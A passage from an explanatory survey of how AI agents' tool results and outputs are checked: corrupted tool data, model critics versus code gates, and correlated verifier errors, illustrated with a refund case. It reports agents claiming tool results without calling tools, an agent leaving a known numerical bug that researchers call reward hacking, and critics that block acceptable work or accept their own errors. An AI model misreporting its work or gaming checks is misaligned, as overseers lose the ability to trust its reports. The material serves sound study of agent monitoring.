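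Removing the publication dates made no significant difference to any of these models. They seem to have identified outdated pages by wording such as "former" or "as of". A status field that contains only "delivered" has no such wording, which is another reason for the harness to compare timestamps itself.

Khatri and colleagues also took 96 queries whose search results agreed and planted a false answer in one result for each. Gemini 3.8 Flash labelled 52.1% of the altered sets of results as containing misinformation, along with 3.1% of the unaltered sets. It therefore missed nearly half of the planted errors, even though it could compare them with the other results.

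Sources can conflict in several ways at once. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) introduces 500 questions whose documents mix valid answers, false ones and irrelevant text. One question asks when Michael Jordan was born. The documents give 1963 for the basketball player, 1956 for a professor of the same name, and a false date of 1998. Some valid answers appear in three documents and others in only one, so a majority vote could discard the professor's date as an error. With Llama 3.3 70B, the best existing retrieval method answered 32.6% of the questions exactly. Accuracy improved when each document was given to a separate copy of the model and the copies debated, but it still fell as support for the valid answers became more uneven.

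### New evidence against instructions to verify

An operator can deal with doubtful tool results by telling the agent to verify them or by giving it a second source for the same facts. *When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) compares these approaches on ToxicBench, a set of data-analysis tasks. In these tasks, a program alters a tool's result before the agent receives it but leaves the underlying table intact. For example, the table shows that Store B has the highest revenue, $450,000, but the result the agent receives attributes that amount to Store A. The agent can find the error by reading the table's rows.

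The main test used 118 tasks, a GPT model and three agent frameworks. Corruption lowered task success by 26 to 39 points: from 0.99 to 0.67 in LangGraph, from 0.98 to 0.59 in smolagents and from 0.92 to 0.66 in AutoGen. These averages understate the harm per corrupted result, because in 14% to 26% of runs the agent never made a call that the program could alter and so never received a corrupted result. In 27% to 53% of the runs that did receive one, depending on the framework, the agent adopted the wrong answer without noticing a problem or checking anything.

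Tao and Yin then tried three remedies on the same tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5. Each adds a second run and uses its answer.

| Method | What the second run receives | Success with corruption | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No second run | – | 0.89 | 16.9 s |
| Ordinary second run | The original question only | 1.00 | 35.9 s |
| Explicit verification | The first answer, with an instruction to check it against the data | 0.90 | 33.6 s |
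| Verification with a checklist | The same, plus a list of things to check, such as units and labels | 0.97 | 39.8 s |

The ordinary second run did best, but its advantage over explicit verification may be partly an artefact of automatic scoring. Human raters examined 20 tasks and judged every corrupted run with explicit verification correct. This gave it a score of 1.00, the same as the ordinary second run, whereas the automatic scorer had given it 0.80. Explicit verification also scored lower than the ordinary second run when nothing was corrupted, so at least some of its shortfall is unrelated to handling bad evidence. The experiment therefore shows no measurable benefit from the verification instruction over an ordinary second run, but it doesn't show that the instruction does harm.

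A plain rerun works here because the program corrupted only one result per task. The tools usually returned correct data on the second run.

Tao and Yin ran a smaller experiment to separate the effect of new evidence from the effect of the instruction to restart or review. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a fully corrupted result for each of 24 questions about three public datasets, on penguins, cars and bicycle rentals, and it got all 24 wrong. It then either started again from the original question or reviewed its earlier work, twice per question, and in both cases received a fresh result from the same query. When the fresh result was correct, 48 of 48 restarts and 47 of 48 reviews succeeded. The one failure ran out of steps while paging through raw data. When the fresh result was also corrupted, all 48 restarts and all 48 reviews failed.

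Changing the evidence therefore took the success rate from nearly 100% to zero, while changing the instruction made a difference of one answer in 48. Bayes' rule would lead us to expect this, because an instruction has no likelihood ratio of its own. It can help only by getting the agent to use its evidence better or gather more.

The agents in this experiment rarely gathered more evidence. Even with full corruption, the raw rows and all other queries stayed accurate, so an agent could have checked a mean by asking for the sum and the count. No agent did so in the reviews where the fresh result was corrupted, although the prompt warned that results might be inaccurate. In those reviews, the second wrong reading agreed with the first, so the model had no contradiction to resolve. Agents made such queries in 10 of the 48 reviews where they had already received a correct result.

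The same thing happened when Tao and Yin let corruption recur throughout a task. In 101 of 1,572 runs, agents checked a wrong answer and then adopted it. In 78 of those, every relevant check returned corrupted data. The other 23 each included at least one unaltered result, but the scorer could identify the correct answer in only one of those runs. There is therefore little sign that the agents rejected a correction.

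Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested whether instructions help when false results persist. When they told six models to verify conflicting results with further tool calls, the share of runs that ended with the planted falsehood fell from 75.4% to 70.0% for web search and from 40.2% to 30.4% for code execution. Labelling search results as having low reliability also helped a little, lowering the web search figure to 70.3%.

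These gains are modest, but instructions still have some value, particularly if they direct the agent to a source that can expose the error. However, an agent can doubt a result and still report it. In code-execution runs where two Qwen models gave the planted wrong answer, their reasoning had mentioned the correct value 64% to 73% of the time.

ToxicBench doesn't show how well this would work in a business. Its main tables are synthetic and tiny, with 4 to 12 rows for the numerical tasks and 3 to 6 for the others, so an agent can check an answer by reading every row, which it couldn't do with a million orders. The planted errors may also be easier to resist than natural ones. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models are more likely to adopt a wrong answer if they already found it plausible, and an arbitrary wrong number may not seem plausible.

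How much a rerun helps is also uncertain. On 20 tasks in an earlier audit, human raters scored the agent at 0.85 both with and without an ordinary second run. On another 16 tasks, the agent succeeded every time without a second run.

Most importantly for the parcel, none of the tasks has an independent second source. Every check reads the same table, which Tao and Yin kept correct. Their results support rereading the data when a result may have been garbled on its way to the agent, but not when the shop's database is wrong.

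## Model-based critics compared with simple checks

Suppose the customer with the missing parcel adds that a neighbour sometimes takes in deliveries and is away until Friday. Ordinary code can compare the shop's status with the carrier's, but it can't work out what this message means for the refund. A language model acting as a critic might, but it can also get the answer wrong, and every call takes time and costs money.

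### What a critic receives and returns

A critic receives an item to judge and something to compare it with. For the refund, the item might be a proposed call to pay $40 on order 4417, which the critic might compare with the customer's messages, the shop's policy and the log of earlier tool results. If the log contains a false "delivered", a critic that reads only the log has little evidence against it, but one that can also call the carrier's tool may detect the conflict.

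Critics also differ in what they return. Some return a single score, which a program compares with a threshold. The model in *Think Before You Act* answers a fixed list of questions about the conversation and gives a probability for each answer. Other critics write an explanation that the agent can use to revise its work, and some save the tests they ran so an engineer can rerun them.

The agent can ignore a critic's objection if the harness only passes it along. If the harness blocks the action instead, the agent has to comply, but a mistaken objection then stops legitimate work. Designers therefore often let the agent revise a blocked action a limited number of times.

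### From self-correction to outside critics

In early systems, a model reread its own answer and tried to correct it. *ToolCritic* (Hamad, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reviews why this often disappointed. Huang and colleagues (2024) traced much of the reported improvement to weak baselines, unfair comparisons and badly designed prompts. Tyen and colleagues (2024) found that models struggled to locate their own mistakes but were better at fixing them once someone had pointed them out. CRITIC (Gou and colleagues, 2024) did better by using feedback from tools, such as a Google search to check a fact.

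Hamad and colleagues trained a separate critic, ToolCritic. They started from correct dialogues about bookings and searches, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet create 2,400 versions with one mistake each, and trained Llama 3.1 8B to spot the mistake and explain it. The eight kinds of mistake include calling a tool before the user has supplied the necessary details, passing wrong arguments, and telling the user that an action succeeded when the assistant never called the tool. ToolCritic caught about 90% of the planted mistakes, and about 80% of its reports were correct.

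They then tested ToolCritic on mistakes that larger models made on their own. It could object once per turn, and the assistant's revised reply went ahead without another check. A dialogue succeeded if the assistant made every necessary tool call and no unnecessary call that changed something. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Assistant | No feedback | Reviewing its own reply | Told only the type of mistake | Given ToolCritic's full explanation |
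|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 14.2 | 16.6 | 20.0 | 27.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 7.4 | 6.3 | 8.2 | 10.6 |

A third assistant, Llama 3.1 70B, varied too much between its two runs for a useful comparison. All three assistants date from 2024, and Hamad and colleagues do not claim that ToolCritic works with tools outside its training data. None of ToolCritic's eight categories covers a wrong tool result. If the database wrongly returned "delivered", an assistant that refused the refund would be reading the result correctly.

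More recent critics can run their own tests and use much stronger models, so the success rates from 2024 no longer describe current systems. New evidence still matters more than an instruction to think again, as Tao and Yin found with Claude Haiku 4.5.

### Gates and critics on the same tasks

Afoud and Wu's VReAct requires checkers to be separate from the agent and their verdicts to be binding. It divides each check into two stages. A gate runs first, at no cost, and a model-based judge then examines only what the gate has passed. The judge answers a question that ordinary code can't, such as whether the retrieved text supports the answer.

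The pilot had 47 runs on questions that each require four lookups among twenty paragraphs. It used Llama 3.1 8B for every role, including judge.

| Configuration | Runs | Correct | No answer | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Agent with a planner | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Agent with gates | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Agent with gates and a planner | 10 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Agent with gates, a planner and judges | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

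Afoud and Wu count a correction when a rejection leads to a different answer that the system then accepts. Eight of the gates' 24 rejections led to corrections, as did one of the judges' three, so the rate was one in three for both. Gates accounted for eight of the nine corrections, but they operated in 27 runs and judges in only seven, and the judges reviewed only what had already passed the gates.

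The judge made one correction, when the agent submitted three dots instead of an answer. Three lines of code could have caught this too, so Afoud and Wu suggest running a judge during development and turning each mistake it catches repeatedly into a gate. The judge was less useful on plans. It rejected all five it reviewed because they didn't guarantee what a search would return, which no plan can do. The rejections happened to help because the agent then worked without a plan.

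The pilot is too small to show much, even apart from the possible effect of loop control. The second pass only repeated the first, so the sample is effectively five questions. The agent with gates alone solved four of them, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 38% to 96% for its success rate. No configuration gave a wrong final answer, so the pilot can't show whether gates or judges are better at catching one. In informal runs with larger models, agents did give fluent wrong answers, and the judge rejected some that every gate had passed.

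In one failed run, the question was about the son of a navigator who explored the eastern coast of a continent for England. The second lookup returned the wrong man, Giovanni Battista Caviglia, and the third returned James Cook. Each result was a name of the right type from a retrieved paragraph, so every gate passed it.

*Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test with current models. Six agents wrote records in a simulated hospital, for example noting which findings someone had already reported to the treating doctor. In about half of the 91 cases, an outside document contained a plausible false statement, such as one naming the wrong side of the body. Each agent worked through the cases with ordinary access permissions, then with eleven added rules, and then with the rules plus a critic that could read every source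 available to the agent. The critic was Gemma 4 31B, a fairly small open-weight model.

Agents made at least one serious error in 19.4% of runs with permissions only, 16.7% with rules, and 13.2% with rules and the critic. The 2.8-point reduction from the rules could be due to chance. The further 3.5-point reduction from the critic is less likely to be due to chance, although the comparison across all six agents was exploratory. No agent worked with the critic alone, so the test can't show whether the critic could have replaced the rules.

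In one case, an agent correctly recorded that nobody had reported a blood clot in a patient's lung, but added in the same record that someone had reported a finding from an earlier X-ray. A reader might have concluded that the doctor knew about the clot. A rule blocked the entry because the cited report belonged to another examination.

Most blocks were mistaken, however. With rules alone, 125 of 196 blocks stopped an acceptable action, and half of those came from one rule that rejected status claims nobody had written a check for. With the critic added, 404 of 595 blocks were unnecessary, which is about three unnecessary blocks for every four runs. Agents could revise and resubmit, so their success rate did not measurably fall. In a hospital, each mistaken block would still require another revision or take up a person's time.

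Serious errors did not fall further when Eminovic and colleagues replaced Gemma with a stronger critic, Claude Sonnet 5.5, for two of the agents. With Sonnet, only 28% of blocks were justified, compared with 32% with Gemma. The remaining errors probably come from false statements that look well supported, in a document that both the agents and the critic read. Agents opened this document equally often whether or not they went on to make a serious error, so they had usually seen the false statement and accepted it.

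Yu and colleagues compared a gate and a critic on the τ²-bench airline tasks by replacing their compiled gates with a model that read the conversation before each call that would change a record. Success on a single attempt was 0.4 points lower with the critic (confidence interval: 5.6 points lower to 4.8 higher). The critic required 347 model calls over 250 runs, and the average run took 37.1 seconds instead of 21.3. With a local model as the critic, agents solved 16% of tasks on all five attempts, compared with 32% with the gates. This is a fairer comparison than the one in Outcome Monitors, where the reviewer inspected tool calls although the faults were in the results.

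### Models propose the tests and a program computes the verdict

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, divide a critic's work between language models and ordinary code. The models choose and run the tests, and a fixed program computes the verdict, so no model can simply declare that the work is correct. The process has five steps:

1. A model breaks the agent's work into separate claims before any testing begins.
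2. Another model lists the conditions that the finished task must meet. It sees only the task and a description of the starting state, so the agent's own account can't lower the standard.
3. A third model looks for flaws in the list, such as a situation that meets every condition but still fails the task.
4. For each condition, one model proposes a test, another runs it, and a third reviews whether the test was adequate.
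5. The program combines the reviewed results into a verdict.

For a refund, one condition might be that the payment ledger shows exactly one payment of the right amount. The log may contain a message from the refund tool that the payment succeeded, but the program doesn't accept this as proof of what the ledger contains. A test has to read the ledger itself. The program then applies these rules:

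| Verdict | When the program gives it |
|---|---|
| Verified | Every condition holds, all the evidence is conclusive, and at least one test examined the final state |
| Supported | Every condition holds and a test examined the final state, but some evidence is limited |
| Partial | No mandatory condition failed, but some condition could not be tested or an optional one failed |
| Unverified | A test or review failed to finish, or all the evidence comes from the log |
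| Refuted | A test conclusively showed that a mandatory condition does not hold |

Sun and colleagues tested the system on 89 command-line tasks from the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.1, with five recorded attempts at each task. The critic had to pick the best attempt. On 53 tasks the attempts were all right or all wrong, so the critic's choice could affect the score only on the other 36.

| Critic | Successful choices, all 89 tasks | Successful choices, 36 mixed tasks |
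|---|---|---|
| Score-only judge, GPT-5.6 Luna | 74 | 24 |
| Score-only judge, best published setting, DeepSeek V4 Flash | about 78 | about 28 |
| Agent-as-a-Verifier, GPT-5.6 Luna | 80 | 30 |

With GPT-5.6 Luna, the score-only judge placed 139 of 180 scores between 0.45 and 0.55, so tiny differences often decided its choice. But the scoring may favor Agent-as-a-Verifier. When several attempts tied for first place, Sun and colleagues gave credit if any of them was correct, although an operator would have to choose one. Agent-as-a-Verifier's five possible verdicts are likely to produce more ties than the judge's decimal scores. The judge also read only transcripts, while Agent-as-a-Verifier ran tests in a reconstruction of the final environment, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of this extra evidence from the benefit of a fixed program.

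The system chose wrongly on six of the mixed tasks. In two, it verified a wrong attempt because its tests relied on the state the agent had left behind. In two others, it refuted the only correct attempt by reading a clause of the task too literally. In the last two, it could not run the decisive tests.

It also found a fault that the benchmark had missed. The task was to write a program that finds the dominant eigenvalue λ of a matrix A, with an eigenvector v such that Av = λv to within rounding error. For a two-by-two matrix whose top row is a, b, the agent's program used the vector (b, λ − a), which is correct in exact arithmetic. After trying 4,083 matrices, the system found one where a was about −5.4 × 10²³ and the true λ differed from it by less than 1. At that size, neighbouring numbers in the computer's format are about 67 million apart, so the computer stored λ and a as the same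 number and λ − a came out as zero. The program returned (−1, 0), for which the second entry of Av is 0.53 but that of λv is 0.

The benchmark's correctness tests had used only one random matrix of each size. Sun and colleagues call the program a case of reward hacking, meaning the agent exploited the benchmark's scoring. It may equally be an ordinary numerical bug, although one of the agent's own tests had exposed such a failure and the agent left the faulty code in place.

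In another experiment, the system sent counterexamples to an agent while it was still working. The agent solved 11 of 12 problems from the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, compared with 8 without the verifier, 73 of 87 Terminal-Bench tasks, compared with 63, and 45 of 50 tasks from the security benchmark CyberGym, compared with 37. Across all three, 30 tasks succeeded only with the verifier and 9 only without it, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. Some of the gain may come from extra effort, because runs with the verifier took about ten times as long and the verifier could send the agent back to work when it tried to stop.

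### When the critic lacks evidence

A critic doesn't always get the full log. Harnesses shorten old history to save space, and an agent that hands a lookup to a second agent may get back only the answer. *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?* (Sheshanarayana and Goli, 2026) measured how this affects verdicts by showing seven models the same recorded runs, first in full and then with some steps hidden.

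When several steps appeared as one combined action, 31.0% of the verdicts that were correct with the full record became wrong or disappeared. The figure was 30.9% when part of the work took place inside a second agent, and 20.3% when a short marker replaced the early history. The type of failure depended on how the critic worked. This table covers the combined actions.

| Critic's procedure | Correct verdicts that became wrong | Correct verdicts replaced by no verdict |
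|---|---|---|
| Judge directly | 15.8% | 0.7% |
| Cite evidence and assess whether it is sufficient | 10.6% | 24.0% |
| Do the same, then audit the verdict | 9.4% | 39.9% |

Judging directly preserved the most correct verdicts but also produced the most wrong ones. This comparison is rough, because each procedure started from a different set of correct verdicts. A shop might prefer a critic that abstains on a doubtful refund if a staff member is available to decide.

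Restoring the hidden steps recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts but made 5.2% of the surviving ones wrong. An operator should therefore keep the full log and give the critic access to it. Missing evidence did not cause all of the loss, however. In a smaller test with two of the models, asking again with the same reduced record recovered 22.5% to 33.1% of the lost verdicts. The loss rates also leave out any verdicts that changed from wrong to right.

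A critic can also see an agent's whole answer and still lack the facts needed to judge it. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Bhaskar Gurram changed one argument in an agent's first tool call, for example from London to Manchester, and let the agent continue. Over 1,085 pairs of runs, wrong answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5% when checked by a program that recomputed the correct tool results. When judged by a panel of three language models, they rose by only 2.5 points. The panel had compared each answer with a short description of the task, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", which doesn't indicate the correct temperature.

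The panel's models date from 2025 or earlier, but a better model would have faced the same problem that human annotators did. Three annotators worked from the same descriptions as the panel, and their majority verdict disagreed with the program's on 18 of 85 runs. The recomputed tool results supported the program in 16 of those runs and the annotators in none.

Agents seldom repaired the planted error. The error turned 286 correct outcomes into wrong ones, and in 157 of these the agent never repeated the call with the right argument. An earlier version of the study reported that rejecting a bad value and recovering from it were unrelated abilities, but Gurram has withdrawn that finding because the measure of rejection mostly reflected whether an agent had called a tool at all.

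Simple rules can also fail badly. Gurram's monitor made GPT-4o mini abstain after a second tool error, or when an answer contained a number that no tool had returned. With the monitor, the agent abstained on 186 tasks with automatically checkable answers. Without it, the agent had answered 100 of these wrongly. Abstaining on 186 tasks at random would have caught about 130 wrong answers. The number rule misfired partly because it also matched list numbering and parts of dates.

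### Which errors suit a gate and which need a critic

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. For each run, they identified where the error began and which controls could have reached it.

| Control | Runs where it could have reached the error | Runs where it was the most direct control |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads evidence the agent ignored | 70 | 11 |
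| Task requirements fixed at the start | 64 | 17 |
| Checking beliefs against the environment again | 41 | 17 |
| Rules for ending stalled runs | 38 | 14 |
| A recorded source for every stored fact | 36 | 20 |

An independent judge can catch the widest range of errors because the evidence was often already in the log. In 68 runs, something in the log contradicted the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven of those. For invented facts, a rule against storing any claim without a source would usually be more direct.

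These counts are estimates of what might have worked, because a language model labelled the runs and nobody reran them with the controls in place. Every run had failed, so the counts also don't measure false alarms, which were the critic's main drawback in the radiology test. An alarm also doesn't ensure a repair, since something flagged a problem in 29 of the runs and no response fully removed the error.

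A simple check is better than a model-based critic when the log or records can settle the question. In Gurram's tests, agents reported tool results without running any tool in up to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model. Wang and colleagues found 25 runs in which a content filter stopped the agents and the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. A few lines of code can find both problems by checking whether the log contains the tool call or the answer.

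False alarms depend on the kind of fact being checked. According to *Look Before You Leap*, they all come from comparisons with an incomplete or uncertain reference. An exact test gives none, because failing it proves that the action is wrong.

An operator needs a critic when the verdict depends on meaning, such as whether a document concerns the right person. A critic can also find mistakes in gates. Yu and colleagues showed a leading model the calls that their gates would have refused in otherwise successful runs. The model correctly accepted three cabin upgrades on basic-economy bookings, which the policy allows. A separate set of hand-written rules had missed the gates' mistake because it contained the same misreading of the policy. But in the retail tasks, the model also accepted six calls that the gates were right to refuse.

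Developers shouldn't rely on a model alone to decide which conditions to leave to code. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) tested this on 73 conditions from a deployed credit agent and found that every model tended to overestimate what a verifier could check. Only 24 of those conditions required judgment, so the size of the overestimate is uncertain. A developer can find out more reliably whether code can check a condition by writing the check and running it on cases with known answers.

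In the parcel case, code should compare the records and confirm that the shop hasn't already paid a refund. A critic can read the customer's message and recognise that the neighbour may have the parcel. It can't determine whether she does, so someone has to ask her.

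## Why checkers miss the same errors, and what more of them buy

Developers who doubt their critic can add a second one, but it helps only if it catches errors that the first misses. Software engineers studied this problem long before language models existed. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program, the versions run in parallel, and the system uses the majority answer. The method should be very reliable if the versions fail independently.

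### Independent programmers, shared mistakes

Knight and Leveson tested that condition in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to authorise a missile launch. The programs were individually very reliable, but two or more failed on the same test substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

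In 1985, Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee published a model in which this happens without any contact between the programmers, because some inputs are hard for everyone. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies the model to AI systems that write software and others that check it. The same arithmetic works for a refund agent and its critic. Suppose half of the shop's cases are easy and half are hard, and that within each half the agent and the critic err independently.

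| Kind of case | Agent makes an error | Critic misses an error | Uncaught error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2% | 10% | 0.2% |
| Hard | 18% | 50% | 9.0% |
| Average | 10% | 30% | 4.6% |

Multiplying the two averages, 10% and 30%, predicts an uncaught error in 3% of cases. The true figure is 4.6%, because the agent makes most of its errors where the critic is weakest. In general, if b is the agent's chance of an error on a given case and t is the critic's chance of missing it:

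share of cases with an uncaught error = (average of b) × (average of t) + covariance of b and t

The covariance, here 1.6 percentage points, is positive when cases that are hard for the agent tend to be hard for the critic too. Ghanem argues that overlapping training data is another reason the same cases are hard for different models, but he reports no experiment of his own.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI programmers. They gave the original specification to 69 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language. As in 1986, a program had to pass 200 tests to qualify, and the 48 that qualified then ran on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed on 429 of those inputs, whereas about 115 such inputs would be expected if the programs failed independently.

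The most common mistake was using the wrong circle. The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which depends on the smallest circle that contains them. Many programs instead computed the circle that passes through all three points, which is larger when the points form an obtuse triangle. Programs in all three languages and from several agents made this mistake. In 81 of the 146 cross-language pairs where both programs failed at least once, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

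In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson pointed out that they had tested only whether failures are statistically independent. Voting can still help when they are not. When Ron and colleagues tried every group of three programs, the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote. However, one very bad program caused more than half of all the single-program failures, and any two better programs outvote it. The other 47 averaged about 173 failures, so voting helped much less with ordinary mistakes. If two programs in a group share the circle mistake, they outvote the third.

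A broader test supports this. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. A vote among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%. That was 44% of the gain that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, the figure was only 24%. Varying the prompt made almost no difference, so rewording the instructions to one model is a poor way to get independent opinions. Programs also failed together more often on extreme inputs, such as those of the maximum permitted size, where a backup would be most useful.

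### Five checks in a row

Verification layers often accept an answer only if every check accepts it, instead of taking a vote. Suppose an agent produces 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 wrong ones, and a check accepts all the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones. After one check, 300 wrong answers remain, so the reliability (the share of accepted answers that are correct) is 1,000/1,300, or 76.9%.

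If the checks err independently, each further check also lets through 30% of the wrong answers that reach it. With p for the share of answers that were correct at the start, f for the false-accept rate and k for the number of checks:

reliability = p / [p + (1 − p)f^k]

Five checks leave 1,000 × 0.3⁵ = 2.4 wrong answers, which gives a reliability of 99.8%.

This formula assumes that every wrong answer has the same 30% chance of passing. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, drops that assumption and lets some errors be harder to catch than others. In a simple version, 500 of the wrong answers pass a check 10% of the time and the other 500 pass 50% of the time, so the average is still 30%. The first check lets through 50 of the easier errors and 250 of the harder ones, for a total of 300, as before.

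But five-sixths of the survivors are now hard errors. The second check lets through 5 easy errors and 125 hard ones, together 43% of the errors it receives. The third lets through 48%. The share rises even though the checks haven't become worse, because each one receives only errors that the earlier checks missed. Most of those are hard errors, which the next check is also more likely to miss.

In Han's model, the correlation ρ between two checks' verdicts on the same wrong answer measures how much the errors differ:

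ρ = (variance of the false-accept rate across wrong answers) / [f(1 − f)]

where f is now the average false-accept rate. In the two-kind example the variance is 0.04, so ρ is 0.04/0.21, or 0.19. At ρ = 0 every error is equally hard to catch. At ρ = 1 each error either always passes or never does, so a second check adds nothing.

Han's main example has an average false-accept rate of 30% and a correlation of 0.3. Instead of two kinds of error, it uses a beta distribution, a standard way to describe a spread of probabilities between 0 and 1. Once a wrong answer has passed j checks, its chance of passing the next is

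[f(1 − ρ) + jρ] / [1 − ρ + jρ]

The first check therefore accepts 30% of the wrong answers that reach it, the second 51%, the third 62%, the fourth 69% and the fifth 74%. Multiplying these gives 0.049, so 49 of the 1,000 wrong answers pass all five checks and the reliability is 1,000/1,049, or 95.3%.

| Checks | Wrong answers left, independent errors | Wrong answers left, correlation 0.3 | Reliability, independent errors | Reliability, correlation 0.3 |
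|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 300 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 90 | 153 | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| 3 | 27 | 95 | 97.4% | 91.3% |
| 5 | 2.4 | 49 | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| 10 | 0.006 | 18 | 99.9994% | 98.2% |

After five checks, the actual share of wrong answers is about 20 times what it would be if the checks were independent. An operator who measured only the first check would not see this gap, because the two columns start from the same number. In this example, it would take about 37 correlated checks to match the reliability of five independent ones.

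Adding a different kind of check is much more efficient than adding more of the same kind. If the second check were fully independent of the first, the two together would leave 90 wrong answers, slightly fewer than three correlated checks do.

Han tested the model only on synthetic data with known correlations. He fitted it to eight simulated verdicts per wrong answer and predicted 95.4% reliability after five checks, when the true figure was 95.3%. The method therefore works if errors behave as the model assumes, but nobody has yet shown that errors in a deployed agent do. The model also treats the checks as interchangeable, which suits repeated calls to one critic better than a mixture of critics and gates.

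### Errors that no check catches

So far, every wrong answer has had some chance of rejection. Now suppose that 10% of wrong answers pass every time. However many checks the operator adds, 100 of the 1,000 wrong answers remain, and reliability can't exceed 1,000/1,100, or 91%. If w is the share of wrong answers that always pass:

highest possible reliability = p / [p + (1 − p)w]

The ceiling depends on how often the agent is right before any checks. If 90% of its answers were correct, the same blind spot would cap reliability at 98.9%. In both cases, the checks together can raise the odds that an accepted answer is correct at most tenfold.

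Critics that all read only the shop's database will all miss the error when the database wrongly returns "delivered". Adding a tenth such critic would not raise the limit on the errors they can catch, but adding a separate source can.

### When another check does harm

The calculations above also assume that checks never reject a correct answer. Real checks do, and they are especially likely to reject some kinds, such as a valid refund with an unusual justification. An extra check improves reliability only if it accepts a larger share of the remaining correct answers than of the remaining wrong ones. A later check may fail this condition even if the first met it easily, because the wrong answers that remain are the convincing ones.

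In Han's example, a check accepts 67% of correct answers on average and 30% of wrong ones. The wrong answers behave as in the previous table, and the correct ones also vary in how easily they pass.

| Checks | Correct answers left of 1,000 | Wrong answers left of 1,000 | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 667 | 300 | 69.0% |
| 3 | 330 | 95 | 77.6% |
| 5 | 181 | 49 | 78.7% |
| 10 | 55 | 18 | 75.1% |
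| 20 | 10 | 6 | 62.3% |

The fifth check still helps slightly, because it accepts 75.0% of the remaining correct answers and 74.2% of the wrong ones. The sixth accepts 76.5% of the correct ones but 77.7% of the wrong ones, so it lowers reliability. If the checks were independent, reliability would keep rising towards 100%. Reliability is highest with five checks, but together they reject more than four-fifths of the correct answers, which might be a worse problem for the shop than the remaining errors.

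Few designers would keep a check that rejects a third of correct answers, and with fewer false rejections, more checks can be added before one does harm. If each check rejected 20% of correct answers at random, the seventh check would be the first to do harm. At 5%, it would be the 32nd, so this effect is unlikely to matter much to an operator with a handful of accurate checks.

### Measured correlations between agents and checkers

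How closely real checkers resemble these examples depends on how much they share the agent's blind spots. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured this for six small open-weight models that answer questions about medical images. When asked in a fresh conversation whether their own answers were correct, the models accepted, on average, 71.0% of their wrong answers.

To test whether a model accepts its own errors only because it is lenient towards everyone, Jin and colleagues had each of six models judge wrong answers from all six without knowing which model had written them. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, they found that all six models still favoured their own errors, with odds of acceptance 2.3 to 8.5 times higher. A judge that accepts 60% of other models' errors would accept 78% of its own at the low end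 of that range and 93% at the high end.

Even when a model answered the question again without seeing its earlier wrong answer, it made the same or a compatible error 79.0% of the time. A narrower test did somewhat better. The researchers had the model look only for a detail on which the old and new answers disagreed, such as the side of the body that a finding was on. This caught 23.9% of the wrongly accepted answers but also overturned 12.1% of the rightly accepted ones.

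These rates are probably higher than is typical for critics. The models are small, and Jin and colleagues found that false acceptance was 22 to 34 percentage points higher on medical images than on general ones.

A critic can also miss a larger share of errors when the agent it checks is stronger. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models solve problems and judge one another's solutions. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions from the weak Llama 3.1 8B, but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. The two Qwen models are related, which may account for some of the drop, but nearly every judge showed the same pattern. Weak models tended to contradict themselves, which is easy to spot, while strong models more often made one early mistake and then reasoned consistently from it.

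Upgrading the agent can still be worthwhile. Suppose an old agent is wrong 40% of the time and a new one 10%, and the critic's false-accept rate rises from 32% to 83%, as in the Qwen example. The share of all answers that are wrong and get past the critic falls from 12.8% to 8.3%. But the critic now stops errors in only 1.7% of all answers, down from 27.2%, so it may no longer be worth running. The models in this experiment date from 2025 or earlier. Current critics are stronger, but they also have stronger agents to check.

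Ordinary code can make correlated errors too. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) studied the rule-based checkers that grade mathematics answers during training. A small model answered each of 24,998 questions eight times, and the correlation between a checker's errors on answers to the same question was 0.53. By the formula for correlated measurements, eight verdicts give only as much information as 1.7 independent ones. The correlation was close to zero for answers with units written as text, but 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots.

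This correlation is across answers under one checker, whereas Han's is across checks of one answer. Some of it may also arise because some questions are harder. It still matters for any agent that resubmits work after a rejection. A rule that wrongly rejects a correct fraction will reject it again unless the agent happens to write the answer in another form.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

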